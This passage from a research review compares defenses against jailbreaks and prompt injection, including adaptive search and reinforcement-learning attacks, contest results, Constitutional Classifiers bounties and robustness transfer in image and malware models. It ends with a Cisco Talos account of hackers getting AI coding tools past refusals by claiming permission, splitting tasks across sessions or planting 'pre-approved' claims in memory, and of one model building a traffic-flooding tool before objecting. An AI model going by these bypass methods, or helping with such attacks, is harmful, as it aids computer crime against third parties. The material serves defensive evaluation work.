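| Screens text with a second model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the rest |
| Relies on a secret the attacker lacks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first was GCG, a gradient-based attack that they ran only on RPO and consider unreliable for text. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes a message, receives the response and a score, and tries again, and training reinforces whatever worked. The search attack keeps a pool of promising messages, has one language model rewrite them and another grade the results, and stops after 800 queries. In the fourth kind, people carried out the attacks.

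In Li and colleagues' comparison, where Circuit Breakers is labeled RR, six generic programs together broke it on 8.3% of requests. The reinforcement-learning attack reached 100%, so programs can beat it too when someone tailors them to it.

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attack had success rates as low as 1% against these defenses, and the search attack raised them to 95% or more. The fuller results show that the size of this increase depends on the underlying model. Each cell gives the fixed attack's success rate, then the search attack's.

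| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, which scored 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against the fixed attack. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate on GPT-5 Mini with or without a defense, so it couldn't have shown any benefit from adding one. Against the search, Spotlighting cut the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a real but inadequate improvement.

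PIGuard did best overall, but at a price. With it, Gemini completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks, down from 74%.

### The contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat all 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but weren't told which defense they faced, or whether there was one.

At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both people and the search attack tried, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations; the best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. This suggests that the program did about as well as a good contestant, and that a crowd is much harder to stop than either.

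### What unlimited computation leaves out

Nasr and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's computation, for a reason Athalye and colleagues gave in 2018. If an attack takes one second against one defense and ten seconds against another, the second defense isn't more robust. They make an exception for defenses that would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver, as good encryption does.

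This shows whether an attack exists but not how many people would find it, and a company deciding which defenses to install needs to know both.

The unlimited budget mattered little, at least for the search attack. Successful attacks took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. But the attacks had generous access. Against the screening models, the search could see the detector's confidence score, and the reinforcement-learning attacker was given the methods section of each defense's paper. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) points out that a deployed filter typically reveals only whether it blocked a message. An outsider might therefore need many more queries than these medians suggest.

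The contest data provide some evidence that a defense can be useful even if attackers can break it. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On one task against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of 9 tries without MELON and 250 with it. A service that suspends accounts after a few dozen alarms would stop most attackers who need that many tries.

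The benefit didn't extend to every model. With GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, the rate rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. Several models did worse with Spotlighting than with no defense. Small differences mean little because contestants chose where to focus their effort, but these results don't support the idea that any defense at least slows attackers down. Nasr and colleagues think screening models are useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one layer among several.

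### Forbidding the word "purple"

Harm is hard to define, which may explain all these failures, because a model can't reliably refuse dangerous requests if nobody can say exactly which ones are dangerous. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) avoided this problem in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* by using an unambiguous rule. An answer is forbidden if it contains the word "purple" and allowed otherwise.

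Researchers wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what color red and blue make, and trained three small models to avoid it. With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided the word on every ordinary test question. GCG, an automated attack, then found suffixes to add to the questions, and with these no model avoided the word more than 3.5% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then adversarially trained the models on ten of those suffixes. The retrained models avoided the word 100% of the time, even with new suffixes that GCG had found against the earlier version. When the researchers ran GCG again on the retrained models, that rate fell to between 0% and 8.7%. A developer who ran only the first test would have reported a perfect defense.

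The training did make the attack require more computation. On one model, GCG first needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps. After the first round of training, it needed at least 100 tokens and over 500 steps, and after the second, 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. But an attacker has to do this computation only once, because the same suffix works on most questions.

A program that checks the finished answer for the word "purple" would stop all of these attacks. Such a check is trivial for "purple" but hard for weapons, where it needs judgment and can make mistakes. Still, the experiment suggests that checking a model's output is more promising than training the model never to produce forbidden content. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the attacker could see all of them, so the percentages are weak evidence about large commercial systems.

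### A defense broken and rebuilt

A 2026 case shows that repairing a defense can have drawbacks. JBShield checks a language model's internal activity for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak attempt, and raises an alarm only if both are strong. Its designers had reported a 0% success rate for adaptive attacks based on GCG in some settings.

JBShield raises an alarm only when it detects both a harm signal and a jailbreak signal. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) targeted that rule with an attack that weakened the harm signal and left the jailbreak signal at full strength. It succeeded 53.4% of the time on Llama-3-8B. JBShield also has a second component that tries to steer the model back to safe answers, but with that component switched on, the attack still succeeded 30.7% of the time.

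Their replacement takes 15 measurements at different points in the model and flags any message whose overall pattern of measurements differs from that of normal requests, whether harmless or harmful. They then attacked it with full knowledge of the defense. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the one that broke JBShield.

The 7% figure depends partly on the step limit. Derya and Sunar allowed 600 steps per request, and the average attempt used 514, so most reached the limit. Successful attempts averaged 181 steps, which is some evidence that a higher limit wouldn't have helped much, but other researchers have not yet tried a different kind of attack.

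The rebuilt defense is also worse at stopping some simpler attacks. It detected 58% of messages written by PAIR, the program that rewords a request after each refusal, while JBShield detected 77%. However, these tests used only 50 messages per attack, and JBShield had the advantage of having seen examples of each attack type. PAIR's messages are fluent, and the model's internal activity looks normal when it processes them. A company that switched to the new defense because of the 7% might make attacks harder for an expert with access to the model's parameters but easier for someone running a black-box program.

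### Safeguards that survived long public tests

The best evidence that a defense can withstand determined attackers comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like the answer to the purple problem, they rely on checking text. Anthropic offered bounties for universal jailbreaks, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that participants in the first program spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* cites 3,700 hours of testing that produced one universal jailbreak.

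Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report further tests of four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count a break as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and as universal if it gets answers to all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
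| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The same idea, also using the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The newest version had only one high-risk break in about 1,736 hours of attack effort, and that break took 30 hours to find. The version still refused only 0.05% of real traffic. No defense in Nasr and colleagues' study did nearly as well, although the tasks differ.

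The ranking of the versions is much less certain than the overall result. If the newest version were as breakable per attempt as the third, 198,000 attempts would produce one break or none about 48% of the time. Even if it were as breakable as the oldest version, the chance would be about 12%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they aren't, since one person may send thousands of variations on an idea. The bounty rules and the target questions also changed between tests.

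A successful attack can also be less useful to the attacker than it seems. Two attacks on the oldest version cut the guarded model's accuracy on a test of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker may therefore get past the filter and still receive a bad answer, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

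Automated search has since got past some safeguards of this kind, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The zero in the table therefore applies only to the people who took part, not to attackers in general. Even so, these jailbreaks required far more than pasting in an old one from social media.

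### What a low score on a fixed set of prompts establishes

Fixed tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them, so developers will keep using them. A bad result proves that an attack works, though a good result doesn't rule out other attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore uses a fixed test as a minimum standard. It combines 67 known techniques into jailbreaks, without adapting them to the model's replies, and counts a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subject areas.

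| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The random test greatly understated how easily an expert could break the first two models, but across models and subject areas, its success rates followed almost the same order as the experts'. A developer can therefore use a fixed test to decide what to fix first, even when its percentages are too low.

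The two zeros are good results, and they mean that copying these attacks is unlikely to work. How much more they establish is a matter of arithmetic. If none of $n$ randomly chosen attacks succeeds, then with 95% confidence the share of successful ones in the whole collection is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 random combinations, the bound is 0.3%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a defense with a perfect score could still be vulnerable to hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks built from the same published techniques. The bound also applies only to that collection, and doesn't cover an attacker who reads the model's refusals and adapts to them.

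## When does robustness to one kind of attack carry over to another?

Protection is certain to carry over in one situation. Suppose a defense gives the right answer after every change in some set $S$. An attacker who can only make changes from a smaller set $S'$ inside $S$ will then fail, however skilled they are and however much they spend. If $\text{Acc}(S)$ is the share of inputs a model still gets right after the most damaging change in $S$, then

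$$\text{Acc}(S') \ge \text{Acc}(S) \quad\text{whenever}\quad S' \subseteq S$$

This rule does not depend on how much effort an attack takes, so something else must explain why a low-effort attack beats a defense that withstood a high-effort one. The low-effort attack may use a change outside the set, as rotations lie outside the set of small pixel changes. The designers may have tested the defense with only one search method and missed damaging changes within the set, which is why the network trained on one-step attacks looked nearly perfect. Or the threat model may have excluded something easy that is unrelated to the size of a change, such as sending a second message or making a tenth attempt.

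The rule also explains why random guesses that beat a gradient search are a warning sign. No guess can do more damage than the worst change in the set, so the search must have missed that change.

The changes allowed under one kind of attack rarely include all those allowed under another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses typical limits for CIFAR-10 pictures of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. A picture has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 limit but is about 16 times too large for the L-infinity limit. A model that withstands every L2 change of up to 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand L-infinity changes only up to about 2.3/255.

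### Why one kind of protection can rule out another

If neither set contains the other, a model may be unable to resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple artificial task. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier must predict it from the example's features.

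Suppose the label $y$ is either 1 or $-1$ and there are 101 features. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. The other 100 are weak: each follows a normal distribution with mean $0.2y$ and variance 1, so its sign matches the label only 58% of the time. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by up to 0.4, while an L1 attacker can make changes whose absolute values total at most 2.

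One option is to add up the weak features and ignore the strong one. The sum has a mean of $20y$ and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign matches the label with probability $\Phi(20/10)$, or 97.7%. The L1 attacker can shift the sum by only 2 toward the wrong label, which lowers that probability to $\Phi(18/10)$, or 96.4%. The L-infinity attacker can shift each of the 100 weak features by 0.4, and therefore the sum by 40, which lowers it to $\Phi(-20/10)$, or 2.3%.

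The other option is to use only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time. The L-infinity attacker can move it from 1 to 0.6, but its sign stays the same. The L1 attacker can use its whole allowance of 2 to move it from 1 to −1, and the classifier is then always wrong.

| Classifier | Unaltered | L1 change of 2 | L-infinity change of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the weak features | 97.7% | 96.4% | 2.3% |
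| Uses the strong feature | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem covers every possible classifier. For attacks of these sizes,

$$\text{Acc}_{\infty} + \text{Acc}_{1} \le 1$$

The average error rate across the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than always answering +1.

In the proof, the L-infinity attacker takes an example labeled +1 and shifts its weak features until they follow the distribution for −1, leaving the strong feature unchanged. The L1 attacker takes an example labeled −1 and flips its strong feature, leaving the weak ones unchanged. Both attackers produce the same distribution of examples, in which the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. If a classifier answers +1 on a share $p$ of these examples, it is right on a share $p$ of those from the L-infinity attacker and $1-p$ of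 those from the L1 attacker. The same argument works with the labels swapped. The classifier's accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to 1, and the worst attacks within the limits can only lower the total.

This conflict does not show up in accuracy on unaltered examples, where a classifier that combines all 101 features in the best way is right 99.2% of the time. The conflict also depends heavily on the sizes of the attacks. If the L-infinity attacker could move each feature by only 0.1, a classifier that adds up the weak features would have 84.1% accuracy against that attacker and still 96.4% against the L1 attacker.

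Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A model can resist this by ignoring the positions where the strong feature might land, but it then relies on weak features that small noise can overwhelm. This may partly explain why hardening MNIST networks against noise left them so vulnerable to shifts.

The theorem doesn't prove that real classifiers must make the same choice. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their artificial data are much simpler than real data. They suggest that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial patterns that behave like the weak features. In their experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 noise scored 66.2% under L1 attack and 53.4% under L-infinity attack, and the total of 119.6% exceeds the theorem's limit. Photographs must therefore contain some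 features that survive both attacks, although the networks may not use them well.

### Malware detectors tested in both directions

Most of the evidence on images comes from testing whether defenses against small pixel noise also stop other attacks. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, trained detectors against two very different attacks and tested every detector against both. Their detector turns a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network, which they update monthly because malware keeps changing.

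One attack works in feature space, meaning that it changes the numbers the network receives. It follows gradients, needs full access to the model, and makes a small change to every pixel of the program's picture. The other attack rewrites parts of the program without changing what it does. It needs only the detector's confidence score and searches for rewrites that lower it. These are averages over five monthly updates and three alarm thresholds:

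| Training | Success of feature-space attack, up to 2/255 | Success of feature-space attack, up to 8/255 | Success of rewriting attack | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Feature-space attack, up to 2/255 | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Rewriting attack on recent malware | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Rewriting attack on older and recent malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

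Training on rewritten programs gave no protection against the feature-space attack. The rewriting attack succeeded 10.2% to 15.0% of the time against the six detectors trained in feature space, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. These differences mean little because results varied widely from month to month, with standard deviations of 7 to 14 points.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to how the changes are distributed. The feature-space attack makes slight changes everywhere in the picture, while rewriting makes larger changes in a few places. This resembles the difference between L-infinity and L1 noise, and neither set of changes contains the other.

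The evidence is much stronger in one direction. A success rate that stays at 100% clearly shows that robustness didn't carry over, but the other attack, rewriting, was weak to begin with, so there was little room for improvement. The rewriting attack got more than 90% of malware past another detector when Li and colleagues checked it. They also tested only on malware that every detector in the comparison had caught, which made the ranking fair but limited the test to the cases that were easiest to detect.

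The feature-space attack may also be less of a threat than its perfect score suggests, because the altered picture may not correspond to any working program. A company worried mainly about criminals who rewrite their malware could reasonably choose the defense that cut the success rate of rewriting to 5.1% and caught as much unaltered malware as before. Its failure in feature space still shows that training taught the detector to handle only one kind of change.

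The detectors failed even against larger attacks of the same kind. Against detectors trained on feature-space changes of up to 2/255, attacks of that size succeeded 3.2% of the time, but attacks of up to 8/255 succeeded 75.9% of the time. Training at 8/255 lowered the success rate of the larger attacks to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

Li and colleagues propose running a detector of each type and raising an alarm if either one does. An attacker would then need a single program that fooled both, which ought to be harder. They haven't tested this, and two detectors would probably raise more false alarms than one.

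### Similar direction, similar distance

Earlier research offers a way to predict such results. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether training a model on fast, unrealistic attacks could protect it against slow, realistic ones. This would save a lot of time, since a gradient attack on a malware detector's features took 0.002 seconds per example, while a realistic attack that modified the program itself took 45 seconds, over 22,000 times as long.

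The answer differed across the three tasks they studied:

| Task | Realistic attack | Slowdown compared with the fast attack | Benefit of training on the fast attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting botnet traffic | Changes traffic within the limits of real networks | 7.9 times | Protected effectively |
| Classifying text | Replaces words with synonyms | 4.7 times | Some protection |
| Detecting malware | Modifies the program | 22,650 times | Little or none |

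Training on more of the fast attack's examples didn't fix the text classifier or the malware detector. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore looked at where the attacks moved their inputs. They compared the directions of the two attacks, and also how far each attack went, a measure they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is distance, $x$ is the original input, and $\hat{x}$ is the attacked version. $x^{nn}$ is the nearest ordinary example that the model correctly puts in the class the attacker wants, such as the most similar harmless program. A value of 0.5 means the attack moved the input half the distance from $x$ to $x^{nn}$.

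The fast attacks on botnet traffic and text moved inputs about as far as the realistic attacks did, and in similar directions. The fast malware attack moved programs much less far and in different directions, so the detector's training included nothing like the realistic attack. The same explanation fits the 2026 malware results, including the finding that training at 2/255 did not stop attacks at 8/255.

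This explanation is sensible, but the evidence that it holds generally is weak. Dyrmishi and colleagues had only three tasks, and they looked for the pattern after seeing which defenses worked. To predict whether a defense will carry over, a developer would also need examples from the realistic attack they hope to avoid training on. A few hundred would be enough to compare directions and distances, which is far less work than training on the attack, but the developer would have to know about the attack and be able to run it.

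### Training on several attacks at once

If protection doesn't carry over, the obvious remedy is to train on every attack that matters. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. One trains on all the attacked versions of each picture, and the other only on the version that does the most damage. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with limits of 4/255 for L-infinity noise and about 7.8 for L1 noise:

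| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity attack | L1 attack | Worst of the two for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Most damaging of the two | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training on both attacks lowered accuracy by about five points against L-infinity noise and four against L1 noise, compared with a model trained only on that attack. That seems worthwhile for a defender who expects both, since an attacker could cut the accuracy of a model trained only on L-infinity noise to 16.4% by switching to L1. Training on L-infinity noise together with rotations and shifts worked about as well, with 65.7% accuracy against the worse of the two.

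On MNIST, training on L-infinity, L1 and L2 noise together worked badly. The best network scored 52.4% when each picture was attacked with the most damaging of the three types, while networks trained on a single type scored at least 71.8% against that type. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the problem to a brightness cut-off that networks learn when trained against L-infinity noise. Below the cut-off, the gradient doesn't show which pixels would be worth brightening.

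That kind of network had 66.9% accuracy against a gradient search with L1 noise, but 15.0% against a search that didn't use gradients. The networks trained on all three types also seemed to resist the gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks used in their training, but this was partly because they blocked the gradient search. Adding an attack to training is therefore not enough if the version used is weak.

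Attackers can also mix their methods. Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift with weaker noise, keeping the total within a shared limit. Neither attack alone could produce these mixtures. For networks trained on both attacks separately, the mixtures lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L1 and L-infinity noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

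Training time is another problem, because running every attack at every step takes longer with each attack added. Wang and colleagues studied 21 attacks, including fog, snow, blur and several kinds of pattern laid over the picture. Their method runs only one attack per step. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, favoring attacks that have recently improved overall robustness when used in training but still trying the others.

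| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy under attack, weighted average | Unaltered pictures | Average training time across three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, hardened against L-infinity noise | 33.5% | 82.9% | – |
| All attacks at every step | 51.5% | 84.6% | 13 hours |
| One attack per step, picked at random | 51.4% | 84.6% | 40 minutes |
| One attack per step, picked by the bandit method | 51.8% | 85.3% | 40 minutes |

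Picking attacks at random worked as well as running all of them, in about a twentieth of the time. The bandit method added less than half a point of accuracy under attack, about the same as the variation between repeated runs. The starting network had already lost accuracy on unaltered pictures during its first round of hardening, so the later gain doesn't mean the extra protection came without a loss of accuracy. An unhardened network of similar size gets about 95% of these pictures right.

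These averages also cover only attacks that the networks had trained on. When Wang and colleagues added the attacks to training in groups, accuracy against two of the groups rose clearly once the networks trained on them. One of these groups included Kaleidoscope, which L-infinity hardening had also failed to stop.

### Which attacks help or harm protection against others

Wang and colleagues also measured how training on one attack affects accuracy against others. They took the CIFAR-10 network hardened against L-infinity noise and trained it on one attack after another for three rounds each, checking its accuracy against 11 attacks before and after. Overall, the drops in accuracy outweighed the gains.

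| Attack used in training | Average change in accuracy across 11 attacks |
|---|---|
| Gabor noise (striped textures) | +6.5 points |
| L1 noise | +5.3 points |
| L-infinity noise | +2.8 points |
| L2 noise | +1.8 points |
| JPEG changes | −9.0 points |

The effects weren't symmetrical. Training on L-infinity noise raised accuracy against L2 noise by 7.7 points, but training on L2 noise lowered accuracy against L-infinity noise by 10.5 points. The limits on the noise make this less surprising, since resisting every L2 change of up to 0.5 guarantees little against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. Training on weather effects and patterns also tended to reduce protection against pixel noise, while training on pixel noise more often helped against the others.

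The ranking isn't a reliable guide to which attacks to train on. The network trained on the attacks in sequence, so a gain may partly be recovery from a loss in the previous round. For instance, it trained on Gabor noise right after snow, which had lowered average accuracy. Three rounds is also short, and training on one of the attacks reduced accuracy against that attack.

The sequence does resemble how developers respond to new attacks in practice, by patching a model they already have. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) warns that such a patch can undo the original protection. It proposes penalizing the model during training when its outputs under different attacks differ widely. If the outputs stay close, accuracy under one attack can't be very different from accuracy under another, so the penalty helps keep the old protection while the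 model learns the new one. The method works only for attacks the developer already knows about.

### One model for several sizes

Changes of different sizes within one family do form nested sets, since every change of up to 1/255 is also a change of up to 8/255. The rule at the start of this section therefore applies, but it guarantees only a minimum. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at several sizes and tested each one at all of them:

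| Network | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| Trained at 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| Trained at 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Adjustable, set to the attack's size | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| Adjustable, always set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% |

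The network trained at 8/255 scored 43.1% against attacks of that size, so it had to score at least 43.1% at every smaller size, and its scores there were far higher. At 1/255, however, it still scored lower than the network trained at 1/255. A defense against a stronger attack can be the worse choice against a weaker one, even when training allowed every perturbation that the weaker attack can use.

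Hou and Liu try to avoid this choice with one adjustable network. The defender enters an expected attack size, and a small added component rescales the network's internal signals to suit it. Across the five columns, this network averaged 74.7%, compared with 69.8% for the one trained at 8/255. It had only 4.6% more parameters.

A defender won't normally know the size of an attack in advance, so the last row is the more realistic one, and its average of 73.1% is still an improvement. The method was less successful on harder pictures. With a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 categories, the adjustable network scored 21.8% at 8/255, while a specialist scored 39.6%. These results also cover only one family of changes, so they don't help with rotations or fog.

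### Defenses that did carry over

Protection sometimes extends well beyond the attack a defense was built for. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) defend against programs that search for a suffix to add to a harmful request. They choose 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tune the language model so that these tokens look promising to the search but make a harmful answer unlikely. If an attack succeeds anyway, its suffix often contains trap tokens that the provider can recognize.

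Across three small open models and five suffix attacks, the average success rate fell from 53% to 1%. This doesn't count jailbreaks that worked but left recognizable traces. With those included, the rate was 8.3%, which is still a large reduction. More surprisingly, Snare also reduced the success of three attacks that don't search for a suffix at all:

| Attack | No defense | Snare |
|---|---|---|
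| Handwritten jailbreaks | 38% | 4% |
| Splitting a request into parts | 41% | 8% |
| PAIR | 17% | 6% |

Du and colleagues argue that every jailbreak, however the attacker finds it, must make a harmful answer likely. Part of Snare's training lowers that likelihood directly, so it could help against attacks that don't resemble a suffix. R2D2, by contrast, had learned to refuse one format.

Some of the benefit may also come from the additional safety training rather than the traps. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to refuse the harmful questions, without traps, and tested them on AutoDAN, a suffix attack. Its success rate fell from 29% to 14% on one model and from 49% to 20% on another, but stayed at about 61% on the third, while Snare brought all three to 1% or less. The traps therefore helped against AutoDAN, but we can't tell from this comparison how much they contributed against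 handwritten jailbreaks or PAIR.

Snare's protection also varied by attack. On Qwen-2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell only from 14% to 10%, while splitting the request succeeded 21% of the time, down from 56%. To check that a model hadn't just memorized the questions from its training, Du and colleagues ran a suffix attack with new and reworded questions, and Snare still worked. They tested only one attack on one model this way, so protection against the other attacks could depend partly on the model having seen the questions in training.

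In Snare's toughest tests, the attacker knew every trap token and had eight times the usual number of search steps, but never succeeded. However, these attackers all used GCG, and Circuit Breakers also looked strong until Nasr and colleagues tailored an attack to it. Snare's results are good evidence that it protects against several published jailbreaks, but skilled people talking to the model over several turns would be a much harder test.

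Detectors that look for altered pictures are another example. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained on pictures from two gradient attacks. It was right 93.5% to 97.5% of the time on four attacks it hadn't been trained on. Another detector in the same comparison scored 89.5% to 94.5%, but two others did little better than guessing on most of the attacks. So whether protection carries over depends on what the defense looks for as well as how similar the attacks are.

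### What predicts transfer, and how well?

The similarity between the changes two attacks make to an input is a better predictor of transfer than the effort the attacks require. Hardening a network against optimized noise usually helps against random noise on photographs but does little against rotations, although random noise and rotations both take almost no effort to produce. Similarity gives only a rough forecast unless one attack's set of possible changes contains the other's.

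One way to see how rough is to compare the protection a model gains indirectly with the protection it would gain from training on the attack itself. Let $R_B(A)$ be the accuracy under attack $B$ of a model trained on attack $A$, and $R_B(0)$ the accuracy of an undefended model. The share of the protection that carries over is

$$T(A \to B) = \frac{R_B(A) - R_B(0)}{R_B(B) - R_B(0)}$$

A share of 100% means that training on $A$ works as well against $B$ as training on $B$ does. Applied to Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, the formula gives:

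| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2 noise | L1 noise | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 noise | L-infinity noise | 75% |
| MNIST | L1 noise | L2 noise | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity noise | L1 noise | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity noise | Rotations and shifts | 4% |
| MNIST | L-infinity noise | L2 noise | 4% |
| MNIST | L-infinity noise | L1 noise | 0% |
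| MNIST | L1 noise | L-infinity noise | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotations and shifts | L-infinity noise | 0% |

The high figures for L1 and L2 noise on MNIST make sense because both limits allow large changes to a few pixels. Rotations and pixel noise have little in common, and almost nothing carried over between them. But training on L1 noise provided 75% of the available protection against L-infinity noise on CIFAR-10 and none on MNIST. The two families of attack are therefore not enough to predict the result, because the size of the changes, the data and any shortcut the network learns can each reverse it.

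The malware detectors fit the same pattern. When detectors were trained on rewritten programs, 0% of the protection carried over to feature-space attacks. In the other direction, the formula gives −27% to 35% for the six detectors, a range too wide to distinguish from zero.

A defense is most likely to carry over if it acts on something that every attack needs. Checking finished answers, as in the purple problem, is one example, and Snare's wider benefits may have a similar cause. But an attacker may still get around such a defense, for example by making the model answer in a form the checker doesn't recognize.

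Models can rank similarly against two kinds of attack even when the attacks' success rates differ. FAR.AI's random and expert-chosen jailbreaks drew on the same collection of techniques, so the similarity account would predict a high correlation between their results, and it was 0.93. Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests had less in common, and some models ranked in opposite orders on the two.

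## Which attacks do real adversaries use, and does that settle what to defend first?

Defenses against one kind of attack often fail against others, so a defender with a limited budget has to choose which attacks to work on. One way to choose is to look at which attacks adversaries use. Field evidence is patchier than laboratory evidence because few attackers disclose their methods, but most of it shows them using simple attacks.

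### What hackers typed into AI tools

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, described logs of hackers' sessions with AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. These tools save logs on the user's computer. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the hackers had exposed the logs online by mistake.

Cisco Talos found that most of the hackers told the model they had permission, and it found no sophisticated encoding. Some claimed to own the computers they were attacking, and others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a program that pays people to report flaws. Some split a job into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions. One stored the claim that all targets were "pre-approved" in the tool's permanent memory to avoid repeating it.

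The models sometimes refused, but often too late or to little effect. One hacker, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, wanted software to flood websites with traffic, and the model objected only after it had built the basic tool. Another hacker switched to a model without safeguards after being refused.

A laboratory result may explain why nobody used encoding. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that safety training has largely stopped fixed tricks, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a template, while attacks that adapt to the model's answers do far better. If encoding rarely works and claiming to have permission often does, even a skilled hacker will claim permission. The logs therefore show which methods were good enough for the hackers, who may be capable of more sophisticated attacks.

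The sample also leaves out anyone careful enough to protect their logs. Cisco Talos chose its cases to show the range of what it had found, so we can't use them to estimate how often each method worked. All of the cases involve computer crime, and people seeking help with biological weapons face much stricter filters.

### Three cases from industry

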